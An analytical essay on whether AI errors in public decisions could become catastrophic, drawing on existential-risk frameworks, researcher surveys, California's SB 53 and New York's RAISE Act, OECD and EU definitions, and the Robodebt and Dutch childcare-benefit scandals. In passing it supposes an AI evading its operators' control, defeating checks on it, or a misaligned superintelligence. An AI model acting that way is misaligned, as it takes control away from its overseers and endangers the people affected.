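# Whether AI errors in welfare, courts and war could amount to a catastrophic or existential risk

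## What is claimed, and what would make an error catastrophic

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI), along with a good deal of simpler software, to help decide who owes the state money, whom a judge holds in jail before trial, and which buildings an air force bombs. A high-stakes public decision like these can deprive a person of income, liberty or life, and in the extreme case it can take a country to war. Both the systems and officials working without them make mistakes, so a fair judgement of the systems has to start from the human baseline, which is the rate and kind of error that people make on the same task unaided.

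Some writers argue that errors by AI systems in welfare, courts and war could grow into a threat to civilisation, or even to the survival of humanity. Others agree that wrongful debts, detentions and bombings are grave, sometimes unforgivable, but argue that the harm is limited. Victims complain, journalists and courts find the fault, and the state switches the system off, while the rest of society carries on. Much of the dispute is about whether the harm is limited in every case, and what limits it.

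### Three versions of the claim

The simplest version of the claim is that errors add up. Total harm is then roughly the number of decisions per year multiplied by the share that are wrong, the harm each wrong one does, and the years until somebody stops the system. A hypothetical agency that makes a million decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong would wrong 20,000 people a year, or 60,000 if nobody intervened for three years. That would be an enormous scandal, but still far from a threat to civilisation. Even a system that wrongly killed a hundred people every day would need more than 270 years to kill ten million. Accumulation alone would cause a catastrophe only if the errors were far more lethal than this, or if nobody ever stopped them.

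A subtler version of the claim is that errors weaken institutions until the state can no longer respond to a later shock, such as a financial crisis, an epidemic or a war. The errors reduce people's trust in courts and tax offices, and perhaps the competence of the staff. Writers on AI risk have developed one form of this claim, called the accumulative hypothesis. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) give the general idea some theoretical support. They distinguish a hazard from the vulnerabilities it strikes and the exposures through which it reaches them, and suggest that the vulnerabilities and exposures may matter most when a complex system collapses. Their suggestion isn't evidence that AI errors have weakened any particular state.

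Another claim is that a single error could set off a disaster. The usual example is nuclear war, where a false warning or a misreading of an enemy's intentions reaches a leader who has minutes to act. One wrong output is enough, without any accumulation of errors, if people have set up the weapons and procedures in a way that lets it start a war. The danger is older than AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom held in *Existential Risks* (2002) that large nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert inevitably carry a significant risk of accidental war, and his argument made no reference to AI.

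### Errors, and things that resemble them

An error is a wrong output, or a wrong use of an output, that nobody intended. If a regime builds a scoring system to persecute a minority, that is misuse rather than error, because the system does what its builders wanted. An AI that pursues its own goal against the wishes of the people who run it is not an error in this sense either. Other things equal, errors should be easier to stop, because nobody works to keep them going until an official has to protect their career. A misuser works to defeat the checks that would stop him, and an AI with its own goals might do the same.

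Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, divide the risks that people create into unintended consequences and hostile acts, but concede that the choice of category is often fairly arbitrary. Bostrom had earlier pointed to a more troubling overlap, in which a state might make its own control systems risky on purpose so that a rival has more to fear. A war that began through such a system would be accidental, even though the state had deliberately created the risk.

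Bostrom also lists a "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways the world could end. Its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Although the programmers made a mistake, the harm comes from a machine that pursues a goal very competently. The case therefore belongs with AIs that have goals of their own, and arguments about it are of little use for understanding a faulty benefit calculation.

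Many public systems are decision-support systems, which rank, flag or recommend, while a person makes the formal decision. At a tax office, for instance, software might sort returns by how unusual they look, and an auditor might work down from the top of the list. The definition of error has to include wrong use because the auditor may treat a return as dishonest when the software has correctly identified it as unusual.

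Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Suppose a caseworker opens a file that software has marked "high risk", finds a receipt missing, and assumes the claimant is hiding something. If the file had been unmarked, she would have phoned to ask about the receipt. She signs the decision either way, but when the file is marked, her check is no longer independent of the software's judgment.

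The size of this effect matters a great deal because "a human makes the final decision" is such a common reassurance. To use invented numbers again, if a reviewer would catch nine errors in ten working alone but catches only three in ten after seeing the recommendation, seven times as many errors get past her, even though she still formally makes the final decision.

### Severe harm, global catastrophe, existential catastrophe

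Severe harm is grave loss to many people that leaves society able to correct the cause and carry on. A global catastrophe is serious damage to human well-being on a worldwide scale. Bostrom and Cirkovic roughly count a disaster as one if it kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, as an influenza pandemic might, even if some region escapes unharmed. They consider a disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, such as a major earthquake, too small to qualify. They deliberately leave the threshold vague within that thousandfold range.

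Their partial list of past global catastrophes includes the Black Death, the 1918 influenza, the two world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. The famine resulted in large part from government decisions that leaders based on inflated harvest reports. Public decisions can therefore kill on this scale without computers when people are too frightened to correct them. This counts against the idea that bad administration is inherently harmless, though it doesn't show that a benefits algorithm could do the same damage.

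"Catastrophic" means very little without a number, and other thresholds are in use. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, the philosopher Toby Ord mentions a definition that requires a single disaster to kill at least a tenth of everyone alive, which today would be more than 800 million people. Ord says the Black Death may have reached that threshold, but the 1918 influenza, which killed a few percent of the world's people, did not. Legislators in California and New York have written their own figures into law.

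For the most extreme outcomes the standard framework is a grid that Bostrom published in 2002. One axis is scope, meaning how many people a risk affects. The other is intensity, meaning how badly it affects each of them. An "endurable" harm is one that its victims can recover from or learn to live with; a "terminal" one kills them or cripples their prospects for good. These are Bostrom's own examples:

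| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom counts a lifetime prison sentence as a terminal harm to the person who serves it. A wrongful life sentence and a bomb dropped on the wrong house therefore both fall into the most severe category of harm for the victim. The difference between these cases and an existential catastrophe is their scope.

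Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, enlarged the grid. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to "crushing", which replaces "terminal". Scope extends past the global to the trans-generational (numerous generations) and the pan-generational (all, or almost all, future generations). An existential risk is at least crushing in severity and pan-generational in scope. The 2008 book with Cirkovic contains an intermediate version, which Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, proposed to replace. Its scope axis awkwardly measures the number of people affected up to "global" and then switches to measuring time, so a harm that ruined one town for ten generations would have no obvious place on it.

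### Why permanence matters more than the death toll

Bostrom (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines it in terms of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen through extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives intact but in a terrible form it cannot escape. Courts and welfare offices would matter most directly in an unrecoverable dystopia, since a regime of that kind would need them to function.

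On these definitions, a very large death toll is not enough to make a risk existential. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as endurable risks because humanity could eventually recover. He says the same of a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, though it might be terminal for the cities involved. He adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. Ord observes that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people without causing civilisation to collapse. He guesses that humanity would survive even a full-scale nuclear war, but doesn't claim to know.

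An existential catastrophe doesn't require a high death toll either. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects defining it as extinction because that leaves out outcomes that may be similarly bad, such as a totalitarian regime taking permanent control of the world. Ord imagines everyone disappearing painlessly at the end of a natural life, in which case humanity loses its future even though nobody dies early.

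The best-known argument for giving permanence so much weight comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes at length in the 2013 paper. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he saw a very much larger one between the two wars. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so the death of the last 1% would prevent nearly all of human history.

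The argument depends on giving weight to people who do not yet exist, which not everyone accepts. Greaves points out that it is much less clear how bad extinction would be on "person-affecting" views, where an outcome's badness depends on its being bad for somebody. The choice of view affects which errors seem most worrying. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, contrasts minimising expected deaths with protecting humanity's long-term potential as rules for reducing catastrophic risk. The first rule judges a targeting error by the number of people it kills, while an error that killed nobody but damaged a society's ability to correct itself might matter more under the second.

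*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to Bostrom's narrow criteria for what counts as an existential risk and accuses the field of ignoring a vast body of work on the history and prevention of genocide. This seems a fair criticism of where researchers have spent their attention. But the distinction between existential risks and other catastrophes still holds, because a crime can be as bad as anything people do to one another and still leave a world able to put the perpetrators on trial.

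When a catastrophe happens, nobody can observe whether it is permanent. Greaves imagines an observer just after a global totalitarian takeover, who could not know for certain whether the regime would last. Claims about existential risk are therefore claims about probability, made in advance and on incomplete evidence.

In Greaves's second example, somebody helps a stranger across the road, and an untraceable chain of effects leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later. It would be strange to call the kindness a catastrophe. One remedy she considers is to count an event only if the chain from it to the loss is predictable, or would survive small changes in the starting conditions. A similar requirement rules out the argument that an AI wrongly refusing a benefit could be catastrophic because it could lead to anything, since rightly refusing one could too. A serious argument has to give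 a reason to expect that errors of a certain kind make disaster more likely.

Bostrom remarks in the 2013 paper that even after a complete collapse of global civilisation, one might expect people to rebuild it eventually. Anyone who predicts a permanent collapse therefore also has to explain why people would not rebuild it.

### Five tests

These definitions suggest five tests to put to any case: size, spread, dependence, correction and recovery.

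Size is how many people an error harms and how badly. A claim of catastrophe fails early if the worst loss anyone can credibly describe is thousands of people in one country.

Spread is whether the harm extends beyond the agency, region or country where it began. If a failure stays local, unharmed neighbours can send help. People also often notice that something is wrong by comparing the affected place with its neighbours.

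Dependence is whether errors coincide. Suppose three agencies each wrongly refuse one applicant in twenty. If their errors are independent, an applicant who deserves help from all three is wrongly refused by all three about once in 8,000 cases. If all three run the same model, and it fails on the same people each time, that happens once in twenty. The total number of wrong refusals is the same, but far more people are refused by all three agencies. Errors are called correlated when they tend to occur together because the systems share a model, data or a supplier.

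Correction is how soon people find an error and stop it. It matters because the usual remedies for public mistakes (appeals, inquiries, compensation) come after the fact and take time. People have years to appeal a wrongful debt, but only minutes to catch a false missile warning. Bostrom and Cirkovic note that an existential disaster would leave no opportunity to learn from experience, so trial and error, which works tolerably well for most hazards, would be useless.

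Recovery is whether society can return to where it was, and it is the test that separates an existential catastrophe from every lesser one.

The versions of the claim depend on different tests. If errors merely add up, the risk depends almost entirely on whether someone corrects them early enough to keep the total harm small. If they weaken institutions, the hard question is whether society can recover, because the courts, newspapers and elections that would repair the damage may themselves be damaged. If one error could start a nuclear war, what matters is the size of the harm and how many minutes there are to correct the error. The error rate hardly matters in that case, because a system that is right 9,999 times in 10,000 could still start the war if its one error is the launch order.

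### What researchers say when asked

People often cite one survey as evidence that AI specialists take the catastrophic claim seriously. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) polled researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of those who took a side, about 36% agreed or weakly agreed that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

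The survey was completed by 480 people in May and June 2022. The results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main publications over the previous three years, about 5% of all researchers who met that standard. Americans were heavily over-represented, and more than a third of respondents had found the survey through Twitter. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority in the field (53%).

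The 36% is weaker support for the claim about errors than it looks. Respondents only had to call a catastrophe plausible. More importantly, Michael and colleagues did not ask how it would come about, so a respondent who feared a hijacked weapon or a machine with its own goals gave the same answer as one who feared an accidental error. Some respondents would have agreed if the comparison had been milder than nuclear war, and Michael and colleagues infer from this that the figure understates serious concern. Others rejected the talk of AI "decisions", arguing that people choose the training data, the evaluations and the uses. All of them answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the result is best read as a record of opinion at that time.

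Later surveys have mostly asked how likely the very worst outcomes are. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That paper also reports that the organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience an adapted version of the question beforehand, and the median answer fell in the band from 40 to 60%. The audience had chosen to come, the wording differed slightly, and two years had passed. Even so, the roughly tenfold gap between the medians is a reason not to quote any one of these numbers as what "experts" think.

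Definitions add to the confusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, depending on who is estimating. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The paper presents this as a gap in safety literacy. That may be right, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety.

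The closest recent survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views between rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a clear global catastrophe is ten times higher for deaths and a hundred times higher for losses, and an outcome could meet the survey's financial threshold without killing anyone. With practical mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Mistaken public decisions are not one of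 those five categories, but the experts rated national security, information and finance among the sectors most vulnerable to most of the risks.

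## The line drawn in law: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Legislators have set the threshold for a catastrophe far lower than the philosophers did. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Bostrom and Cirkovic's figure of ten million deaths is 200,000 times higher. New York has since adopted the same definition as California in its RAISE Act. Both laws regulate the companies that build the largest AI models, and their drafters were thinking mainly of weapons, hacking and loss of control. An error in a welfare office or a court would be hard to fit under the definition, mostly for reasons other than the number of people harmed.

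### The definition, piece by piece

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must behave in one of three listed ways.

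A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. The scoring tools that courts and welfare offices have traditionally used need a tiny fraction of that, so the definition can apply only when an agency uses one of the largest models or a product built on one. Even then, the duties fall on the company that trained the model, and a benefits department that buys access to it and uses it carelessly has no obligations under SB 53.

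The phrase "materially contribute" is fairly broad. The model need not be the main cause of the harm, so a bad recommendation that an official signs could still qualify. New York's legislators at one stage wanted to count a harm only if it was a likely result of what the developer did and the developer had played a substantial part in bringing it about. They dropped that stricter language, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

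Under SB 53, death, serious injury (which the law doesn't define) and property damage count as harm, but loss of liberty doesn't. If judges wrongly jailed 10,000 people on a model's advice, the harm counted would be zero unless some of them were badly hurt in jail. Wrongful welfare decisions are harder to classify. Property can be tangible or intangible, which might cover money that the state wrongly collected, but it's less clear that a claimant has "lost" a benefit she never received.

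The list of conduct is the hardest requirement for an error to meet. It covers three kinds: expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of the developer or user; and conduct without meaningful human oversight that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Those crimes generally depend on a guilty state of mind. A clerk who stops someone's pension because she misread a form hasn't stolen anything, and it's hard to see how a model that made the same mistake would have. The wording about oversight is a second obstacle, since in most public systems a person formally makes the decision. A lawyer could argue that an official who approves files in batches isn't exercising meaningful oversight, and automation bias lends that argument some support, but the lawyer would still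 have to show that the error amounted to one of the crimes.

### What the exclusions do to public errors

Suppose a model's poor advice to a state's child-protection service contributes to two deaths a month. After three years, 72 people have died, well over the threshold, but in dozens of separate cases. The single-incident rule excludes this kind of harm however large it grows. It also excludes the slow weakening of institutions, which no single event causes. One could argue that the incident was a faulty software update and that every later death arose from it. The statute doesn't define "incident" on its own, so a court would have to decide.

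The exemption for lawful activity of the federal government matters most for war. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, exceeded the 50-death threshold, but a lawful American military operation falls outside the definition however many people it kills. Whether a particular strike was lawful is often disputed, and the dispute may take years to resolve or never be resolved.

The same exemption excludes the error that could kill the most people. If a frontier model misread radar data and a president launched nuclear missiles on its advice, the launch would be a single incident with an enormous death toll, and the advice might count as expert-level assistance in the release of a nuclear weapon. SB 53 would still not treat the risk as catastrophic if the launch was a lawful act of the federal government. State and county agencies get no such exemption, but other parts of the definition would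 probably exclude their errors.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists the federal exemption and the narrowing of various definitions among changes made "to address opposition concerns". It records a political bargain and contains no argument that federal activity is safer than anyone else's.

The committee gave a more principled reason for the list of conduct, which was that each item had previously required expert knowledge that a frontier model could now supply. A working group convened by Newsom had advised policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society is already used to from earlier technology such as search engines. A wrongful benefit decision fails that test, because governments have always been able to make one without AI. The reasoning resembles a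 comparison with the human baseline, and it is sound when applied to what a model can do on one occasion. But it doesn't account well for an error that a model repeats across a whole caseload before anyone notices.

The definition fits poorly with Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047, a stricter predecessor, in 2024. He objected partly because that bill took no account of whether an AI system "involves critical decision-making or the use of sensitive data", and he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 still selects models by computing power and makes no special provision for critical decisions. California already addresses those separately by requiring its Department of Technology to compile an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. An inventory can help officials find a faulty system, but it doesn't establish how bad a failure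 would be.

### How the line moved

The same committee's *SB 53* (2025) for a July hearing shows the bill as it stood on 8 July, two and a half months before Newsom signed it. The differences from the final text are considerable:

| Element | Draft of 8 July 2025 | Signed on 29 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm above $1 billion | Damage to "rights in money or property" | Damage to or loss of property, ignoring falls in share value |
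| Event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Human role in criminal conduct | Limited intervention | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Federal government | No exemption | Lawful activity exempt |

The committee proposed lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 in July. That change alone broadened the law, but most of the others narrowed it. For public decisions, the removal of "course of conduct" mattered most, because the phrase could describe an agency sending out wrong bills for years. "Rights in money", which was also dropped, would have fit wrongful debts better than "property" does. Even so, the July draft probably wouldn't have covered an honest administrative error, because, like the final law, it required the model to have a listed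 dangerous capability.

New York reached the same position after rewriting its law. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amending bill, introduced on 8 January 2026, repealed and replaced the December text.

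Gluck compared the two states' laws that same month and found that their definitions of catastrophic risk were identical, including the exclusions. She was working from the amending legislation before Hochul signed it on 27 March. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also treats the definition as shared. The laws differ in other ways. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, although both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

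California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself.

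California's figure of 50 is likely to stay for some time, because the law's required annual review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, the Department of Technology must review three definitions every year, all of them about which models and companies the law covers.

### Two other ways to draw the line

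*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines four terms in order of severity. An AI hazard could plausibly lead to harm. An AI incident is one or more events in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An incident is serious if somebody dies or if another of the listed harms is grave. A serious incident is a disaster if it disrupts a community or society so badly that it may test or exceed the capacity of that community or society to cope using its own resources.

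The OECD's highest category, disaster, sets no minimum number of deaths. It comes close to the test of recovery, although coping with a disaster is different from returning to normal afterwards. The scale also allows for slow harm, since a series of events can count as one incident and a disaster may last a long time. But a disaster can be local, so a failure that overwhelmed one small town could qualify even if the rest of the country carried on as before. The OECD's terms are guidance for governments and are not legally binding.

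The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An incident with a single victim can qualify. The Act's incident-reporting rules apply to high-risk systems, which include many that judge eligibility for public benefits or assist judges. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would usually not cover a targeting error.

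In the AI Act, "systemic risk" means the risk that the most capable general-purpose models will have large effects on the EU market, public health, safety, rights or society, which can spread through the many products built on them. The Act presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, which the California committee notes is a tenth of California's threshold. Of the official terms discussed here, "systemic risk" comes closest to the tests of spread and dependence.

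A hypothetical case shows how much the schemes differ. A health department uses a frontier model to recommend who should keep home care, and officials approve its recommendations in batches. After an update, the model misreads one code on the form. Over 18 months the department wrongly ends care for 40,000 people, and 60 of them die as a result. An auditor then finds the fault, and the department restores care within weeks and pays compensation from its own budget.

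| Scheme | How it would classify the case | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Outside "catastrophic risk" | No listed conduct, and probably no single incident |
| OECD | Serious AI incident, short of a disaster | People died, but the authorities coped |
| EU AI Act, if it happened in the EU | Serious incident | An indirect death is enough |

The EU would not call the event itself a systemic risk, but regulators might treat it as evidence of one if they found that the same fault could appear at any other agency using the model.

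Small changes to the story could change how it is classified. If hospitals filled up and the department needed outside help to keep people alive, the case could become a disaster under the OECD's definitions, but its status under California law would not change. Suppose instead that the model escaped its operators' control and seriously injured 51 people in one afternoon. A foreseeable and material risk of that would be catastrophic under California law, even if hospitals treated everyone by evening. Under the OECD's definitions, the event would be a serious incident.

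### Why set the threshold so low?

The best argument for a low threshold is that the law has to work before a disaster happens. A large developer has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, assess its models against that plan, and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. If the threshold were ten million deaths, a company could more easily conclude that no such risk was foreseeable and skip the work. Engineers can reason about a threshold of fifty deaths, and courts can check it. The precautions should often be the same at either threshold, because a model that could help someone release a pathogen in one building might also help them release it in a city.

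The California committee hoped that incident reports would help people deal with harms before they became catastrophes. It also quoted the International AI Safety Report, which warns that acting on thin evidence may prove unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. New York's supporters made a similar case for acting quickly. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* cites a warning that the chance to set up effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely".

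The argument against the legal threshold is that it makes the word "catastrophic" lose its meaning. One bad train crash could cause 51 serious injuries, and a society can absorb a billion dollars of property damage without lasting harm. The definitions in the previous section class both as severe harms. The committee described the original figure of 100 as a "high threshold" that would capture "only the most dire situations". That figure is high for an ordinary accident but far below the scale of the events Bostrom writes about. A developer that reports a catastrophic risk to California could mean anything from an accident that injures 51 people to the end of civilisation.

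This blurring seems tolerable in the law itself, which mainly makes companies assess and disclose risks they ought to examine anyway. It does more harm when people use the legal label in the wider debate, because California's definition can include risks far smaller than a global catastrophe and exclude public errors that have ruined tens of thousands of lives.

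## Wrongful welfare debts in Australia and the Netherlands

Under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. Many of them owed nothing. In the Dutch childcare-benefit affair, which lasted longer, the tax authority reclaimed benefits from tens of thousands of parents, often a whole year's payments because of a small mistake. Both cases involved software, and official inquiries have documented both in unusual detail.

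### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia works out welfare payments by the fortnight, so a recipient reported her earnings for each two-week period. The tax office supplied her annual income. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights of the year and subtracted what she had reported for each one. The welfare agency then invited her to explain any excess. If she couldn't show that she had reported correctly, it demanded that she repay part of her benefit.

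Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose her job, and live on benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no earnings in each of those thirteen fortnights. The software averages her earnings to A$1,000 for each of the year's twenty-six fortnights, so it counts A$13,000 as undeclared income. If each extra dollar of earnings reduced her benefit by 50 cents (a simplification of the real rules), she would receive a bill for A$6,500. All the numbers used in the calculation were correct, and the only mistake was to assume that she had earned the money evenly over the year.

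Income averaging failed on typical cases because few recipients had a stable income. According to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, under 3% of people on youth payments and around 5% of those on Newstart, the unemployment benefit of the time, had a stable income over a financial year. Among those whose income varied, more than 90% had periods when it differed from their average by over A$100 a fortnight.

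Recipients could rebut the inference, but the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, and a casual worker might need payslips from a café that had closed. Some faced a penalty on top of the debt. The lobby group Self-Employed Australia published extracts from the official inquiry's report, in which the commissioner called it "an extraordinary assumption" that a debt produced by averaging meant the recipient had failed to report a change in income.

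According to the same extracts, before the scheme staff had reviewed about 20,000 files with income discrepancies for each year. At the 2017 peak, the agency was sending out 20,000 debt notices a week, according to *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens political party. The comparison is loose because a file review isn't a notice, but it shows how much faster a faulty inference could reach people under the scheme.

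*Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Other counts of the people affected range from 440,000 to more than 500,000. The BBC's *Robodebt* reported that the inquiry found at least three known suicides resulting from the policy and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind".

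### Why it took four years to stop

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 left out both the averaging and the legal problem. By the end of 2016, public criticism was strong enough that the department paused the scheme, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. In April 2017 he found the scheme consistent with the law, and it resumed.

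The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet submission in 2015. The Commission called both cases serious corrupt conduct but had too little admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution. It cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister.

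Robodebt still counts as an error, because there is no sign that anyone meant to bill people who owed nothing. But by 2017 it had defenders inside the government, much as a deliberate abuse would have.

When people appealed, members of the administrative tribunal set aside debts that rested on averaging, but the department kept pursuing other people for such debts. It did not appeal the tribunal's decisions to a higher level, where a ruling would have attracted more attention. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the official inquiry, recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-instance decisions on social security and that the agency alert senior officials to cases that raise important legal questions.

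In September 2019 Australia's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of income averaging were unlawful. That November the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court and stopped raising debts from averages alone. The fault was the same in every file, so a court could settle the matter quickly once somebody brought the right case.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

The Netherlands pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the account after the year ends. Parents must also pay part of the childcare bill themselves. For years, a parent who couldn't prove to the tax authority that she had paid her full share lost the whole year's benefit. For example, a parent with a €12,000 benefit whose own share was €1,000, and who had receipts for only €900, would lose all €12,000. A proportionate rule might have cost her a tenth of the benefit at most. The Council of State, the country's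 highest administrative court, upheld the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

From 2013 the authority also used a risk-classification model, a program trained on past applications to identify those likely to contain mistakes. The model gave each application a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand without seeing what had raised the score. For part of that time, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The regulator also faulted tax officials for using nationality in their own searches for organised fraud and for keeping old records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities.

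The model contributed to the harm by making some parents, especially foreigners, more likely to be checked, but it didn't calculate what they owed. The all-or-nothing rule turned a missing receipt into a debt of thousands of euros. Officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency those parents used. They also labelled some debtors as guilty of "intent or gross negligence", which barred those debtors from an ordinary repayment plan. The authority would probably still have ruined many families without the model. If the rule had been proportionate, a parent the model wrongly flagged would usually have faced an unpleasant audit and a modest bill.

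The Dutch tax authority was also warned early. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its lawyers, advised that it had acted wrongly in one of the group investigations and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set the advice aside. The National Ombudsman criticised the same investigation that year, but the practice ended only after pressure from journalists and a few persistent members of parliament, and the Council of State's reversal.

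A Dutch parliamentary committee said in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative courts. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that something similar could happen again.

The government had recognised 43,753 victims by the end of 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the lower house of parliament. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on a partisan news site, summarises a court judgment about one mother. The authority reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from her over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. It deducted the debts from her housing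 and health benefits, then seized part of her wages, leaving her €1,359 out of about €3,718 gross a month. She said she lost her home twice, which the State did not dispute.

The most disturbing charge is that the debts led to parents losing their children. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, initially counted 1,115 children of recognised victims whom the authorities had placed in care between 2015 and 2020, and the count later rose. But when it compared these families with similar ones, it found no sign that the affair had made child-protection measures more likely on average. The count alone doesn't show that the affair separated a thousand children from their parents, though the debt could still have been decisive for some families.

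### Is any of this about AI?

Robodebt used no artificial intelligence, only arithmetic such as dividing by 26, so one could reasonably object that it has no place in an argument about AI risk. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina compares the scheme to giving a task to an underqualified employee and blames human judgement for the failure, a view the anti-corruption findings support.

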